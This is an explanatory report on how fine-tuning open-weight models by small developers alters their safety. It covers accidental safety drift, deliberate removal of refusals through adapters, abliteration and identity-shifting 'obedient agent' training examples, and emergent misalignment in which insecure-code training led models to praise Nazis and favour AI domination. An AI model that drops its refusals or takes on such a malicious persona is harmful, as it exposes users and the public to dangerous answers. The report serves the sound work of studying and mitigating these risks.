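# Safety risks of open models fine-tuned by small developers

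## Open weights, fine-tuning and safety testing

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and change. Meta, Alibaba, Google and many other companies release such models on model hubs, websites like Hugging Face where people publish and download models. Other people then modify the models, often by fine-tuning them, which means training them further on a smaller set of examples, and publish the results. A modified model is called a derivative. The organisation that trained and released the original is the upstream developer, and whoever modifies it is a downstream developer.

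Downstream developers range from individuals to large corporations. In *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) expect their number to grow. Much of their work is useful because an upstream developer is unlikely to have the staff or sector knowledge to adapt its model to every hospital, law office and factory. But fine-tuning can change how safely a model behaves, and a small downstream developer may lack the people, money or knowledge to detect the change.

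### How a model comes to refuse

The weights are numbers. A small language model has about 8 billion of them, and at two bytes each they fill a 16-gigabyte file. To write text, a computer passes the input through layers of multiplications by these numbers and produces a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of one).

Pretraining determines most of what the weights encode. The upstream developer runs trillions of tokens of text through the model and repeatedly adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable. The resulting base model continues text well but does not reliably follow or refuse instructions.

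A second, much shorter phase of training adds those habits. The developer shows the model examples of good answers, including refusals of harmful requests. People or other models then compare pairs of answers, and the developer adjusts the weights towards the preferred ones. The result is an instruct model, which follows ordinary instructions and declines many dangerous ones. Developers test the model by red-teaming, or deliberately trying to make it behave harmfully, to find its faults before users do. A common measure is the refusal rate, the share of harmful test requests that the model declines.

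A model's ability to refuse harmful requests depends on the same weights as its grammar and its knowledge of chemistry, so a developer who fine-tunes the model for a purpose unrelated to safety can still disrupt its refusals.

The instruct model is also the right reference for judging a derivative, and the choice of reference can reverse a finding. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) reports a large safety improvement in one medical derivative, Aloe-Beta, whose score for unsafe answers fell from 59.7% to 23.9%. But the 59.7% is the base model's score, before any refusal training by the upstream developer. The comparison shows that Aloe-Beta's makers, who included safety examples in their data, taught the model some caution. It doesn't show whether a clinic would have been safer with the ordinary instruct model.

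### Four ways to make a derivative

In full fine-tuning, the downstream developer continues training the model and updates every weight. The computer must store each weight, its current correction and a running history of its past corrections. In a common setup, this takes about 16 bytes of memory per weight, or 128 gigabytes for an 8-billion-parameter model, which is more than many data-centre chips have.

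Developers can avoid most of the cost of full fine-tuning by training an adapter. In the usual method, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), the developer freezes the original weights and trains a small set of extra ones. For a grid of weights W in the model, the developer trains two thin grids, B and A, and the modified model uses W + BA. If W measures 4,096 by 4,096, it has about 16.8 million entries. With a rank of 16, B and A together have about 131,000, or 0.8% as many. Developers can publish the adapter alone, and others can load it on top of the original model.

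Merging combines the weights of two or more models with a common ancestor, in the simplest case by averaging them number by number, and needs no training. The last method, quantization, compresses a model by storing each weight less precisely. Going from 16 bits per weight to 4 shrinks the 16-gigabyte file to roughly 4 gigabytes, small enough for an ordinary laptop. People who quantize a model usually want its behaviour to stay the same, but rounding billions of numbers may change it. Developers often combine these methods, so a single download may be a quantized merge of two fine-tuned models.

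### A clinic company and its twenty minutes

Take a company of five people that sells clinics an assistant for answering patients' messages. It downloads an open 8-billion-parameter instruct model and trains it on 10,000 past clinic conversations of about 1,000 tokens each, or ten million tokens in all. A standard rule of thumb gives the computation this needs:

C = 6 × parameters × training tokens

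The 6 is the number of arithmetic operations per weight per token, of which about two run the text through the model and four work out and apply the corrections. For the clinic company, C = 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × 10⁷ = 4.8 × 10¹⁷ operations. A data-centre chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second finishes in 1,200 seconds, or twenty minutes. Three passes over the data would take an hour. Training an adapter would take somewhat less time, since the computer can skip the corrections to the frozen weights.

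Pretraining the same model on 15 trillion tokens would take 1.5 million times as much computation, or about 57 years on that one chip. So the company can alter in under an hour a model that only a large organisation could have built. The fine-tuning estimate doesn't include time to check whether the model still refuses the requests it refused before.

### Open weights and paid fine-tuning services

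The company could instead have fine-tuned a closed model, whose weights stay private. Several developers of closed models sell this as a service. The customer uploads examples, the developer trains a modified copy on them, and the customer uses that copy over the internet without receiving its weights. The developer can screen the examples, test the copy before making it available, monitor how customers use it, and withdraw it if something goes wrong.

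Screening does not always stop harmful fine-tuning. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that researchers removed the safeguards of GPT-4, a closed OpenAI model, by fine-tuning it on 340 adversarial examples. In such a case, the company can still intervene because the unsafe copy is on its own servers.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that monitoring, filtering and banning users all require control over access to the model, and that a developer permanently loses this control when it releases the weights. The released weights retain the effects of refusal training, but anyone who has them can often reverse it easily.

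AISI also lists benefits for users, and most suit the clinic company well. The company can run the model privately, so patients' messages don't go back to the provider. It can adapt the model to its task and pay only for computing. It can also rely on the model staying available and unchanged because no provider can reach its copy, but that lack of access is also the main danger.

### Three ways a derivative can be unsafe

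People often run together three kinds of unsafe derivative that have different causes and probably need different remedies.

The clinic company's most likely problem is accidental loss of refusals. In a close parallel, *JMedEthicBench* (2026), which tests medical safety in multi-turn Japanese conversations, gives the open general-purpose model Qwen3-8B a safety score of 5.60 and its medical fine-tune, II-Medical-8B, 4.50. Nothing suggests that the medical model's makers wanted the drop. Such a change is safety drift, an unintended shift, in either direction, in a model's measured safety after fine-tuning for another purpose.

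Other developers remove refusals on purpose. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* describes 2024 experiments in which Lermen and Rogers-Smith used adapters on quantized models to undo the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat. They found this easy and cheap, even for the 70-billion-parameter version. Safety-stripped models also circulate outside the laboratory. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) audits small models from Hugging Face, including derivatives whose makers removed refusals or trained on harmful data. Some makers have harmless reasons, such as frustration with a model that refuses to write violent fiction, but their models will also answer other people's requests.

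Fine-tuning on a narrow set of flawed examples can also cause broad harmful behaviour that nobody intended, known as emergent misalignment. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained models to write computer code with security holes that the models did not disclose. Some of the resulting models then gave malicious advice and spoke in favour of AI domination in conversations unrelated to code. Unlike a lost refusal, emergent misalignment can cause harm even when the user asks for nothing harmful, so a patient with an innocent question could get a dangerous answer.

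Williams and colleagues also count a derivative as adding risk if it leaves the safeguards alone but makes the model more capable at something legitimate that an attacker can also use.

In the older and stricter sense, a misaligned system pursues ends that the people responsible for it do not want. Emergent misalignment fits that sense reasonably well, at least as a description of behaviour. Accidental loss of refusals mostly does not, since the weakened model still does what its user asks, though it now also complies with users it should refuse. A model whose safeguards were deliberately removed does what its maker wanted, so calling it misaligned makes sense only if one specifies whose aims it conflicts with.

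Much of the technical literature uses "misalignment" more loosely. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* applies "safety misalignment" to weakened guardrails in general, and *SafeTune* (2026), which presents a software library for finding and repairing safety drift, says that harmless fine-tuning "erodes alignment". This usage is understandable because researchers call the training that produces refusals "safety alignment", and so describe damage to those refusals as misalignment. But a headline about "misaligned" medical models may then mean only that they refuse less often, while readers could easily take it to mean something stranger.

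### How close open models are to the best closed ones

The risk from losing a safeguard depends partly on the model's capabilities. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measures how many days open models are behind closed ones by taking an open model's score on a combined index and looking back to the first publicly available closed model that reached it. On 3 December 2026, the leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind. The leading American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. These figures exclude laboratories' unreleased models, so open models may be further behind the best models in existence.

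The lag looks longer in cybersecurity. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report an October comparison by the research group Epoch AI in which the best open model, GLM-5.3, scored 160 and the leading closed models had reached 171. GLM-5.3's score fell between those of two OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 from March and GPT-5.5 from April, which put it six to seven months behind. Some of the scores are based on only a few tests. AISI's own evaluations, from July, found a lag of four to seven months, compared with six to ten through most of 2025.

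The measured lag also depends on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?*, an undated comparison across 17 benchmarks, put the lag at four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. One plausible reason is that developers can tune their models, knowingly or not, to public questions.

None of these numbers describes the clinic company's model very well, because the leading models are too large for five people with one rented chip to fine-tune (Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters). Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a finding from August 2025 that is a better guide for small developers. It found that models that fit on consumer graphics chips match frontier performance within a year or less. If that still holds, small developers at the end of 2026 can modify models about as capable as the best of late 2025.

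### The argument for new rules

The case for treating small developers' derivatives as a problem in need of new law has five premises.

1. Fine-tuning alters a model's safety, even when the developer has no such intention.
2. Small developers often miss the change.
3. Nobody can recall the copies once a derivative is public.
4. A derivative's faults pass to other models.
5. The added harm is large enough to justify new rules for derivatives.

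The first premise has considerable support, and *SafeTune* cites replications across several families of open models and with LoRA adapters. But "alters" is a weaker claim than "damages". Nakao and Takemoto (2026), in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, compared 14 medical models with their general-purpose counterparts and found no significant overall safety benefit from medical training. This does not show that such training always does harm.

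On the second, *Safety Direction Adapter* warns that organisations may reuse other people's fine-tunes without repeating the original safety training. That makes unnoticed faults likely, though the paper does not count them. The third is close to certain for any model that people have downloaded, but it matters much less for a derivative with twelve downloads than for one with a million. The argument does not strictly need the fourth. If it is true, a fault in an obscure model can do damage far from where it started. Otherwise, the harm is limited to each derivative's own users and the people they affect.

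Most of the disagreement is about the fifth premise. The other premises could all be true even if the marginal risk were small. Marginal risk is the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing models and tools. Someone who wants a model that never refuses can already download one with its safeguards removed, and does not need the one the clinic company weakened by accident. The clinic's patients, however, did not choose a weakened model and may not know they are using one.

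Even if the added harm were large, that would not settle who should be responsible for preventing it. Williams and colleagues worry that rules imposed directly on downstream developers would be hard to enforce, because these developers are so numerous and varied, and would burden the smallest most. They propose starting with voluntary guidance and obligations on upstream developers, and reserving direct obligations for downstream developers who can still raise risk to an unacceptable level.

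## How ordinary fine-tuning changes a model's safety

The case for new rules starts from the premise that fine-tuning changes a model's safety even when the developer doesn't intend it to. That premise is now hard to dispute, but the usual size of the change is much less certain, as is whether a particular model will become safer or less safe. This is partly because different ways of measuring safety can produce opposite results for the same model.

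### What counts as safety drift

To measure drift, a tester sends the same harmful requests to the instruct model and to the derivative, with the same settings, and scores both sets of replies by the same method:

drift = safety score of the derivative − safety score of the instruct model

A negative result means the derivative is less safe. The score is usually either the refusal rate or the share of replies that a judge, normally another AI model, considers harmless. Drift can also affect behaviour unrelated to refusing. In *SAFE-DRIFT* (2026), fine-tuning on programming examples made a model better at Python and increased its stereotype bias.

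A drop in a model's safety score doesn't show whether its maker intended it. The public models in *Safety Direction Adapter* include an "abliterated" version of Meta's Llama-3.2-1B, meaning its maker tried to delete the internal signal behind refusals. It scored only 1.9 points below the instruct model on safety, while Sushi-Coder, a programming model built on Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B, lost 13.5 points. A tester therefore needs evidence about the training, such as the data or the maker's description, to tell whether safety was removed deliberately or lost by accident.

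Drift also differs from a general loss of ability. Careless training can make a model worse at everything, including refusing, so *Lost in Refusal* (2026) tested whether this explains drift. One fine-tune had raised the share of unsafe replies in Korean by 14.1 points, as measured by an automated classifier, and had also made the model worse at the task it was being trained for. The researchers then made two random changes to the original weights, each by the same amount in every part of the model. These moved the unsafe share by +0.3 and −0.3 points, which is indistinguishable from no change. In another experiment, they trained a small multilingual model, Tiny Aya Global, to summarise news. Its summaries clearly improved, but its unsafe share in Korean still rose by 4.5 points. These were exploratory checks on a few training runs, but they make it unlikely that drift is only a general loss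 of ability.

### The first clear demonstration

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) was the first clear demonstration that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. The researchers fine-tuned Meta's open Llama-2-7b-Chat and, through OpenAI's paid service, the closed GPT-3.5 Turbo. They tested the models with 330 harmful instructions, thirty for each of eleven categories that the two companies' usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 graded every reply from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate was the share of replies with the worst grade.

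After a single pass of training on Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary requests and answers, the harmfulness rate rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2. With Dolly, another such collection, it rose from 4.5% to 23.9% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.6% to 12.1% for Llama-2.

An attacker can weaken a model's safeguards far more, using much less data. When Qi and colleagues trained on 100 openly harmful examples instead, the rates reached 91.8% and 80.0%. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, Llama-2 still avoided the worst grade on about 84% of the harmful instructions, so a model weakened by accident can still have some safeguards.

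Larger training steps and smaller batches of examples generally made the loss of safety worse, so a developer who departs from the recommended settings can weaken a model's safety more, even with the same data. The fine-tuned models also complied more consistently with requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than with others, a difference hidden by an average over all eleven categories.

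Qi and colleagues suggested that fine-tuned models might be forgetting their safety training, or that training for helpfulness might conflict with harmlessness. Both ideas are plausible, but they don't explain why some harmless datasets weaken safety much more than others.

### Why harmless data can weaken refusals

The best-known explanation is that a refusal depends mostly on its opening, because each token a model produces depends on the ones before it. Once a reply begins with "I can't help", even a base model will probably carry on refusing, because text with that opening usually continues that way. Safety training can therefore do well on its own tests by making a few opening words more probable while barely changing the rest of the model's behaviour. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) calls this shallow safety alignment, and reports that promoting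 refusal openings in an unaligned model brought its measured safety close to that of an aligned one.

Ordinary fine-tuning makes a model more likely to open its response with an answer, because nearly every training example answers the request. Once the model has begun to answer a harmful request, little stops it from finishing. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model opens with a refusal 98% of the time for a certain harmful request. The log-odds of refusal are ln(0.98/0.02) ≈ 3.9. If fine-tuning lowers them by 3, the model refuses 71% of the time, and if it lowers them by 4, the model refuses 47% of the time. A tester who always takes the most probable opening would still see a refusal at 71% but would see an answer at 47%.

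An attack by Qi and colleagues shows how much the opening of a reply can matter. They wrote ten examples with no harmful content, in which the model announced a new identity as an obedient agent and began its replies by agreeing. Training on these examples raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 0% to 87.3%. The shallow account has held up since, and *ShallowDefend* (2026) treats it as established. But it can't fully explain the damage, because maths problems, programming tasks and general questions do very different amounts of it even though they all come with answers.

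A second line of explanation looks for similarity between the new data and either the upstream developer's safety data or known harmful examples. The link to harmful examples is easy to write down. Each example has a gradient, the direction in which the weights would have to move to make its answer less probable, and training moves them the opposite way. If g is the gradient of a harmless example, h that of a harmful one and η the size of the step, then one training step on the harmless example changes the error on the harmful one by about

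−η (g · h)

When g and h point in similar directions, g · h is positive and the error falls. The model becomes slightly more likely to give the harmful answer, even though it was never trained on that answer.

In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on 100 Alpaca examples chosen for gradients like those of harmful data, and separately on 100 random Alpaca examples. A judge model graded replies to 520 harmful requests from 1 to 5 (most harmful). Llama-3.2-3B scored 1.11 before training, 1.76 after full fine-tuning on the random examples and 3.70 after the selected ones. For Qwen3-1.7B, the scores were 1.24, 2.92 and 3.68. But with a LoRA adapter on the Llama model, the selected examples did no more harm than the random ones (1.18 against 1.31).

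Springer and colleagues nonetheless think that similarity explains too little, because tasks that look alike can have very different effects. Their objection seems right for similarity of topic or wording, but it is weaker for similarity of gradients, which was used to find the hundred damaging examples. However, a developer can't see gradients by reading the data.

### The geometric account

Springer and colleagues propose instead that the path of training bends towards the weights that matter for safety. Their argument treats a model's weights as a point in a space with one dimension per weight. Fine-tuning moves the point by some amount Δθ. For a small move, the damage to a skill such as refusing is roughly

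damage ≈ ½ Δθᵀ F Δθ

F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sharply the model's replies change as the weights move in each direction. The researchers found that a few directions account for most of the sensitivity of safe replies, so moving the weights in the other directions barely changes those replies.

This makes drift look surprising. If d out of n directions are sensitive, a random move has on average only d/n of its squared length in them. That fraction is tiny when n is in the billions, and the random changes in *Lost in Refusal* were harmless. There is no obvious reason for training on dialogue summaries to affect refusals in particular, so one might expect it to be nearly as harmless as a random move.

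The proposed answer is that training doesn't go in a straight line. Let g now be the gradient of the new task at the start, t the training time, and H the matrix that describes how the gradient changes as the weights move. The early part of the path is

Δθ ≈ −t g + ½ t² H g

Even if the fine-tuning gradient g avoids the sensitive directions, its product with the Hessian, H g, may not. In that case, movement into those directions grows with t², where t is training time. Damage grows with the square of that movement, or t⁴. Doubling the training time would therefore multiply the early damage by sixteen, so a developer who checked the model after a few steps could see nothing wrong shortly before its refusals failed.

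The mathematics is sound if its conditions hold. The doubtful condition is that H g points into the sensitive directions to a meaningful extent. Springer and colleagues say that computing the curvature needed to check this still takes too much computation. They instead measured how far the finished updates overlapped with the sensitive directions, but an update can overlap with them without having curved into them during training. With full fine-tuning, the overlap mostly separated the more damaging datasets from the milder ones. With LoRA, the cheaper method that small developers have good reason to prefer, the overlap showed no clear relation to harm.

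The paper's results don't quite support its claim that all the fine-tuning increased harmfulness. Llama-3.2-3B scored 1.11 before training and 1.10 after LoRA training on either dialogue summaries or maths problems.

A result in *Lost in Refusal* also fits the damage formula rather poorly. Under the formula, applying a quarter of the finished update should cause a sixteenth of the damage, or about 0.9 of the 14.1 points. The share of unsafe replies instead rose by 4.0 points, averaged over three training runs. The formula describes a different quantity, so this result doesn't refute it, but it suggests caution about using the formula to predict what users will see.

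The geometric account may still be right about why unrelated training affects refusals at all. But none of these explanations yet lets a developer predict from the dataset and model how much safety the model will lose, so developers still need to test for it.

### How much safety models lose

Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) introduced SafeTune in *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift*. In that paper, they fine-tuned four instruct models on up to five kinds of harmless data, always using LoRA adapters and training for one epoch. They averaged each model's refusal rates over seven sets of harmful requests. Fifteen of the sixteen fine-tuned models refused less often than the instruct models they were made from, and the other's refusal rate did not change. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

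| Model | Refusal rate before | Maths | Code | General instructions | Medical | Legal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.3% | −2.8 | −29.2 | −39.9 | −23.8 | −28.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.1% | −5.6 | −64.5 | −44.2 | −15.7 | −35.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 70.1% | 0.0 | −22.9 | −26.4 | not tested | not tested |
| Qwen3-4B | 65.5% | −4.6 | −0.3 | −31.1 | not tested | not tested |

The average change in how often models refused harmful requests is about −23 points, but hardly any of the models were close to it. Training on maths lowered refusal rates by at most 5.6 points. Training on code cut Llama-3.2-3B's rate from 78.1% to 13.6% but barely changed Qwen3-4B's. Each figure comes from a single training run, so small differences between them mean little, but Llama's drop is too large to dismiss for that reason.

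Models that other people have published show smaller losses. In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi compared derivatives from Hugging Face with their instruct models on five sets of harmful requests. The eight Llama models lost 4.9 points of safety on average. However, one of the eight is the base model from before instruction training, not a fine-tuned version of the instruct model, and it had the largest loss, 17.5 points. Without it, the average loss is about 3.1 points, and almost two thirds of that comes from one model, Aegis-SFT-DPO.

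The four Qwen derivatives gained 0.7 points on average, but one lost 13.5 points and another gained 18.5. The maker of the model that gained 18.5 points had trained it to call software tools. That model also refused harmless requests about 30 percentage points more often than the corresponding instruct model, so much of its apparent safety may be a general reluctance to answer, which would raise a score based only on refusals.

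These averages don't represent public models in general. Han and Takahashi started from about 2,700 derivatives, filtered them by keyword, used an AI model to score their documentation, and then picked a varied set by hand. The resulting sample favours well-documented models and includes deliberately unsafe ones. All the models in this comparison have under two billion parameters.

The gap between average losses of 23 points and 3 points probably has several causes. Seth and colleagues counted refusals, whereas Han and Takahashi counted harmful compliance, and a model can stop refusing without giving a harmful answer. Public developers also use many different fine-tuning recipes, some of them gentler. The larger figure is not an estimate of the expected harm from a typical download.

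The effect of fine-tuning on safety also varies with the languages used in training and testing. For *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, researchers translated harmless data into nine languages and used it to fine-tune Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. In some combinations of training and test language, the models complied with adversarial requests four times as often as before. General ability scores did not reflect these changes. A developer who trains a model in one language and tests it only in English could miss the loss of safety.

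Khan, Winecoff and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Drift After Fine-Tuning*, examined 100 models, including widely used medical and legal derivatives and others that they fine-tuned under controlled conditions. They found large changes in safety, both for better and for worse. Many models improved on some safety tests and got worse on others, which makes it hard to summarize a model's safety in a single score. The results also count against the simple claim that fine-tuning makes models less safe.

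### Medical models as a hard case

The medical studies from the previous section variously reported a loss of safety, a gain and no significant overall benefit. These results don't strictly contradict one another, because the studies concern different models, references and kinds of harm.

Seth and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on 8,000 consultations between patients and doctors. The model's refusal rate fell from 87.0% to 57.5% on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, and from 96.0% to 81.5% on AdvBench, another such set. It began to answer requests such as how to synthesise illegal substances. Its score on medical exam questions fell only slightly, from 52.5% to 50.6%, so a clinic that tested only medical accuracy would have missed the drop in refusals.

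Even here, the results depend heavily on the choice of test. When the same team trained the larger Llama-3.1-8B on medical data, the derivative refused 79.5% of HarmBench requests but only 22.1% of AdvBench requests. The smaller clinical model had refused a higher share of requests on AdvBench than on HarmBench. A developer who ran only one of the two tests could have judged the 8B derivative either reasonably safe or very unsafe, depending on which test they chose.

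Fine-tuning on medical data can also do harm that no refusal test would detect. In *SAFE-DRIFT*, fine-tuning improved performance on medical exam questions but lowered truthfulness scores under every standard method of choosing the training examples. Most of the examples that helped with the exam also affected the behaviour the researchers wanted to preserve. Their own selection method reduced the side effects, but exam performance was somewhat lower. If this is typical, a clinic may have to choose between a model that does somewhat better on medical questions and one that is somewhat more truthful, which is a harder problem than filtering out bad data.

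Seth and colleagues trained a credit-risk assistant on 1,035 loan decisions. Its refusal rate on generic harmful requests fell from 91.5% to 87.5%, a drop that a busy developer might ignore. But on prompts designed to elicit unfair lending, the share of replies that justified decisions by sex, religion or another protected attribute rose from 66.7% to 95.8%.

The paper also describes a collapse in refusals on these lending prompts, from 8.3% to zero, but the original model rarely refused them either. The reported percentages are all multiples of one twenty-fourth, so the test may have had only 24 prompts, with refusals falling from two to none. The increase in biased justifications is better evidence of a problem, and it also shows that the instruct model was already unsuitable for lending before fine-tuning.

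### How far to trust the measurements

Some measured safety drift is measurement error. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained four small instruct models on five harmless datasets, saved each model after every epoch, and sent the models 1,840 harmful requests. Models trained on ARC, a set of school science questions with one-letter answers, often replied to the harmful requests with a single letter. These models may have lost the ability to converse, but their one-letter replies gave no harmful help. Llama Guard, a widely used safety classifier, still marked many of the replies as unsafe. For one Qwen model, the measured harmfulness rate rose from 6.8% to 35.8% after ARC training.

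The two largest increases in their comparison both came from Qwen models trained on ARC. They also reported the version that did best at its task for each pairing of a model with one of the four datasets that had checkable answers. Harmfulness rose in eleven of these sixteen cases and fell in five. Apart from the two Qwen increases on ARC, eight of the nine increases were under three points. These results are much milder than SafeTune's, although both groups used small Llama and Qwen models with LoRA.

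The disagreement is clearest for Qwen3-4B, which both groups trained on grade-school maths problems. Seth and colleagues found that refusals fell by 4.6 points, while Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that harmful replies fell from 27.0% to 8.5%. Both results could be correct, because a model that explains the dangers of a request and gives only general information hasn't refused but has done little harm. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues scored the same replies for both compliance and harm, more counted as compliant than as harmful. For their smallest model, the two measures often moved in opposite directions.

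The length of training also differed, which may explain a good part of the gap. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that safety generally got worse in the first and second epochs and then improved. By the fifth, their two 8-billion-parameter models were about as safe as they had been at the start. The researchers don't know why. Qi and colleagues and Seth and colleagues both took their main measurements after one epoch, which may be close to the point when safety is lowest. A developer who keeps training until accuracy stops improving could end up with a safer model than the ones they measured. The fourth-power law doesn't predict this recovery, but it covers only the early part of training.

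The choice of test requests can also reverse a conclusion about safety. After maths training, Llama-3.1-8B was safer than its instruct model on one set of harmful requests and less safe on another. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* reports surprising variation in safety results after seemingly inconsequential changes to the fine-tuning setup. Temperature, which controls how often the computer picks a less probable token, also influences the results. That makes sense if refusals depend on a few opening words, because a model that is about as likely to refuse as to answer can do either each time it is sampled.

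These objections are serious, but they don't account for all the evidence of drift. One-letter replies can't explain the drift in the clinical model, which learned from written consultations and gave real answers to illicit requests. They also can't explain the drift after fine-tuning on Alpaca and Dolly, whose answers are mostly ordinary prose. Random noise is a poor explanation for a fall of 64 points, and in *Lost in Refusal*, random changes to the weights did not reproduce the effect. Safety losses also outnumber gains in most comparisons with usable counts. The exception is Han and Takahashi's four Qwen models, which split evenly between losses and gains.

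The objections undermine any general figure for how much fine-tuning reduces a model's safety. If the clinic company trained a model on its 10,000 conversations, the model's refusal rate could fall by thirty points or by two, or the model could end up slightly safer than before. The company couldn't tell which had happened from its good intentions or the harmlessness of its data.

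## How narrow training can cause broad misbehaviour

Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behaviour that follows narrow training. Most patients who write to a clinic's assistant ask harmless questions, such as what to do about a rash or a missed tablet, but it can still affect the answers they get. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) adds two conditions to the definition. The misbehaviour must extend beyond the subject of the training data, and it must not be merely a loss of ability. A model trained on bad medical advice that then gives bad medical advice doesn't meet the first condition, because it has only learned what was in its data. It would be emergently misaligned if it also told someone short of money to rob a bank.

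*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) distinguished broad misbehaviour from a mere lack of refusals by fine-tuning a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had never trained to refuse. Before fine-tuning, this model gave harmful answers only in a few narrow areas. After fine-tuning on wrong advice, it misbehaved about as broadly as the ordinary GPT-4o did after the same training. A model can therefore lack refusals without being broadly misaligned, and refusal training gave no real protection in this experiment.

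### The insecure-code experiment

Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, paired with replies that contained security holes the requests hadn't asked for. Unsurprisingly, the trained model wrote insecure code 80% of the time, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*. The researchers then asked it eight open-ended questions unrelated to programming, such as how to make money quickly or what to do when bored. Many answers were ordinary, but others recommended violence or praised Nazis.

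A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and, to exclude gibberish, above 50 for coherence. On the eight questions, 20% of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned, against 0% for the original GPT-4o. However, the researchers had chosen these questions because they brought out interesting behaviour. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the rate was 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. The lower figure is the better guide to how the model would behave with ordinary users.

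*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes two of the controls. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure replies but changed the requests so that the user had a legitimate reason to ask for flawed code, such as teaching a class. Neither produced broad misbehaviour in the original tests. The researchers also fine-tuned a model to accept harmful requests as a comparison, as co-author Owain Evans explains in a talk also titled *Emergent Misalignment*. The amount of data mattered too, as models trained on 500 different examples showed little misalignment, according to The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler*.

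The teaching control is the most informative because that model learned to write the same insecure code but showed almost no misbehaviour. The code alone therefore can't explain the misbehaviour, and the context in which the model learned to write it must matter. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the teaching data and also found almost no misbehaviour on the plain questions. But when they added a note about preparing materials for a class to the same questions, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned, compared with 0.3% for GPT-4o. In GPT-4.1, at least, the teaching context had limited the misbehaviour to similar prompts but had not prevented it.

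### A general trait that fits narrow data

According to Nature Asia's (2026) summary of the version published in *Nature*, Betley and colleagues suggest that training a model to behave badly in one task reinforces that type of behaviour elsewhere. This describes the effect more than it explains it. Wang and colleagues propose a mechanism. During pretraining, a model learns to imitate many kinds of character, including malicious and sarcastic ones. Fine-tuning on insecure code favours any change that makes such code more probable, including strengthening a malicious character. That character also behaves badly in other ways, so the model's behaviour gets worse in areas the training data didn't cover.

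A simplified calculation, which is not from their paper, shows why this account fits the controls. Suppose that a model's replies come from a blend of a careful character and a malicious one, and that training shifts the blend as evidence would:

new odds of malicious = old odds × P(reply | malicious) / P(reply | careful)

The malicious character is more likely to write a security hole that nobody asked for, so each such example raises the odds of that character. If a teacher asked for flawed code, both characters would supply it, so the ratio is close to 1 and the odds hardly change. Real training doesn't follow this rule exactly. If it did, thousands of examples would make a model malicious nearly all the time, but the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave mostly acceptable answers.

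The main evidence for the account comes from activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many features, ideally with one recognisable meaning each. They picked the 1,000 features, out of 2.1 million in GPT-4o, whose activity had increased most after training on bad data. They then added each feature to the model's activations as it wrote, to see which ones changed its behaviour.

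The feature with the strongest effect normally responds to quotations from morally dubious characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misbehaviour in the fine-tuned versions, which is much better evidence than a correlation. Some reasoning models trained to give bad answers mentioned a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports similar features in four open-weight models. Adding single features raised misalignment to as much as 62%. The researchers also searched a million web documents for the likely origins of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

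### Evidence against a single evil character

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that talk of an evil persona hides a more ordinary process, in which a model generalises from its training examples to similar prompts. They took 822 real chatbot prompts and measured how far each one lay from the centre of the training data, using activations from the model before the harmful fine-tuning:

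distance = 1 − cos(prompt activation, average training activation)

The nearer a prompt was, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. This figure slightly overstates the method's performance because the researchers report the layer of each model that gave the best correlation, but the pattern held across many layers.

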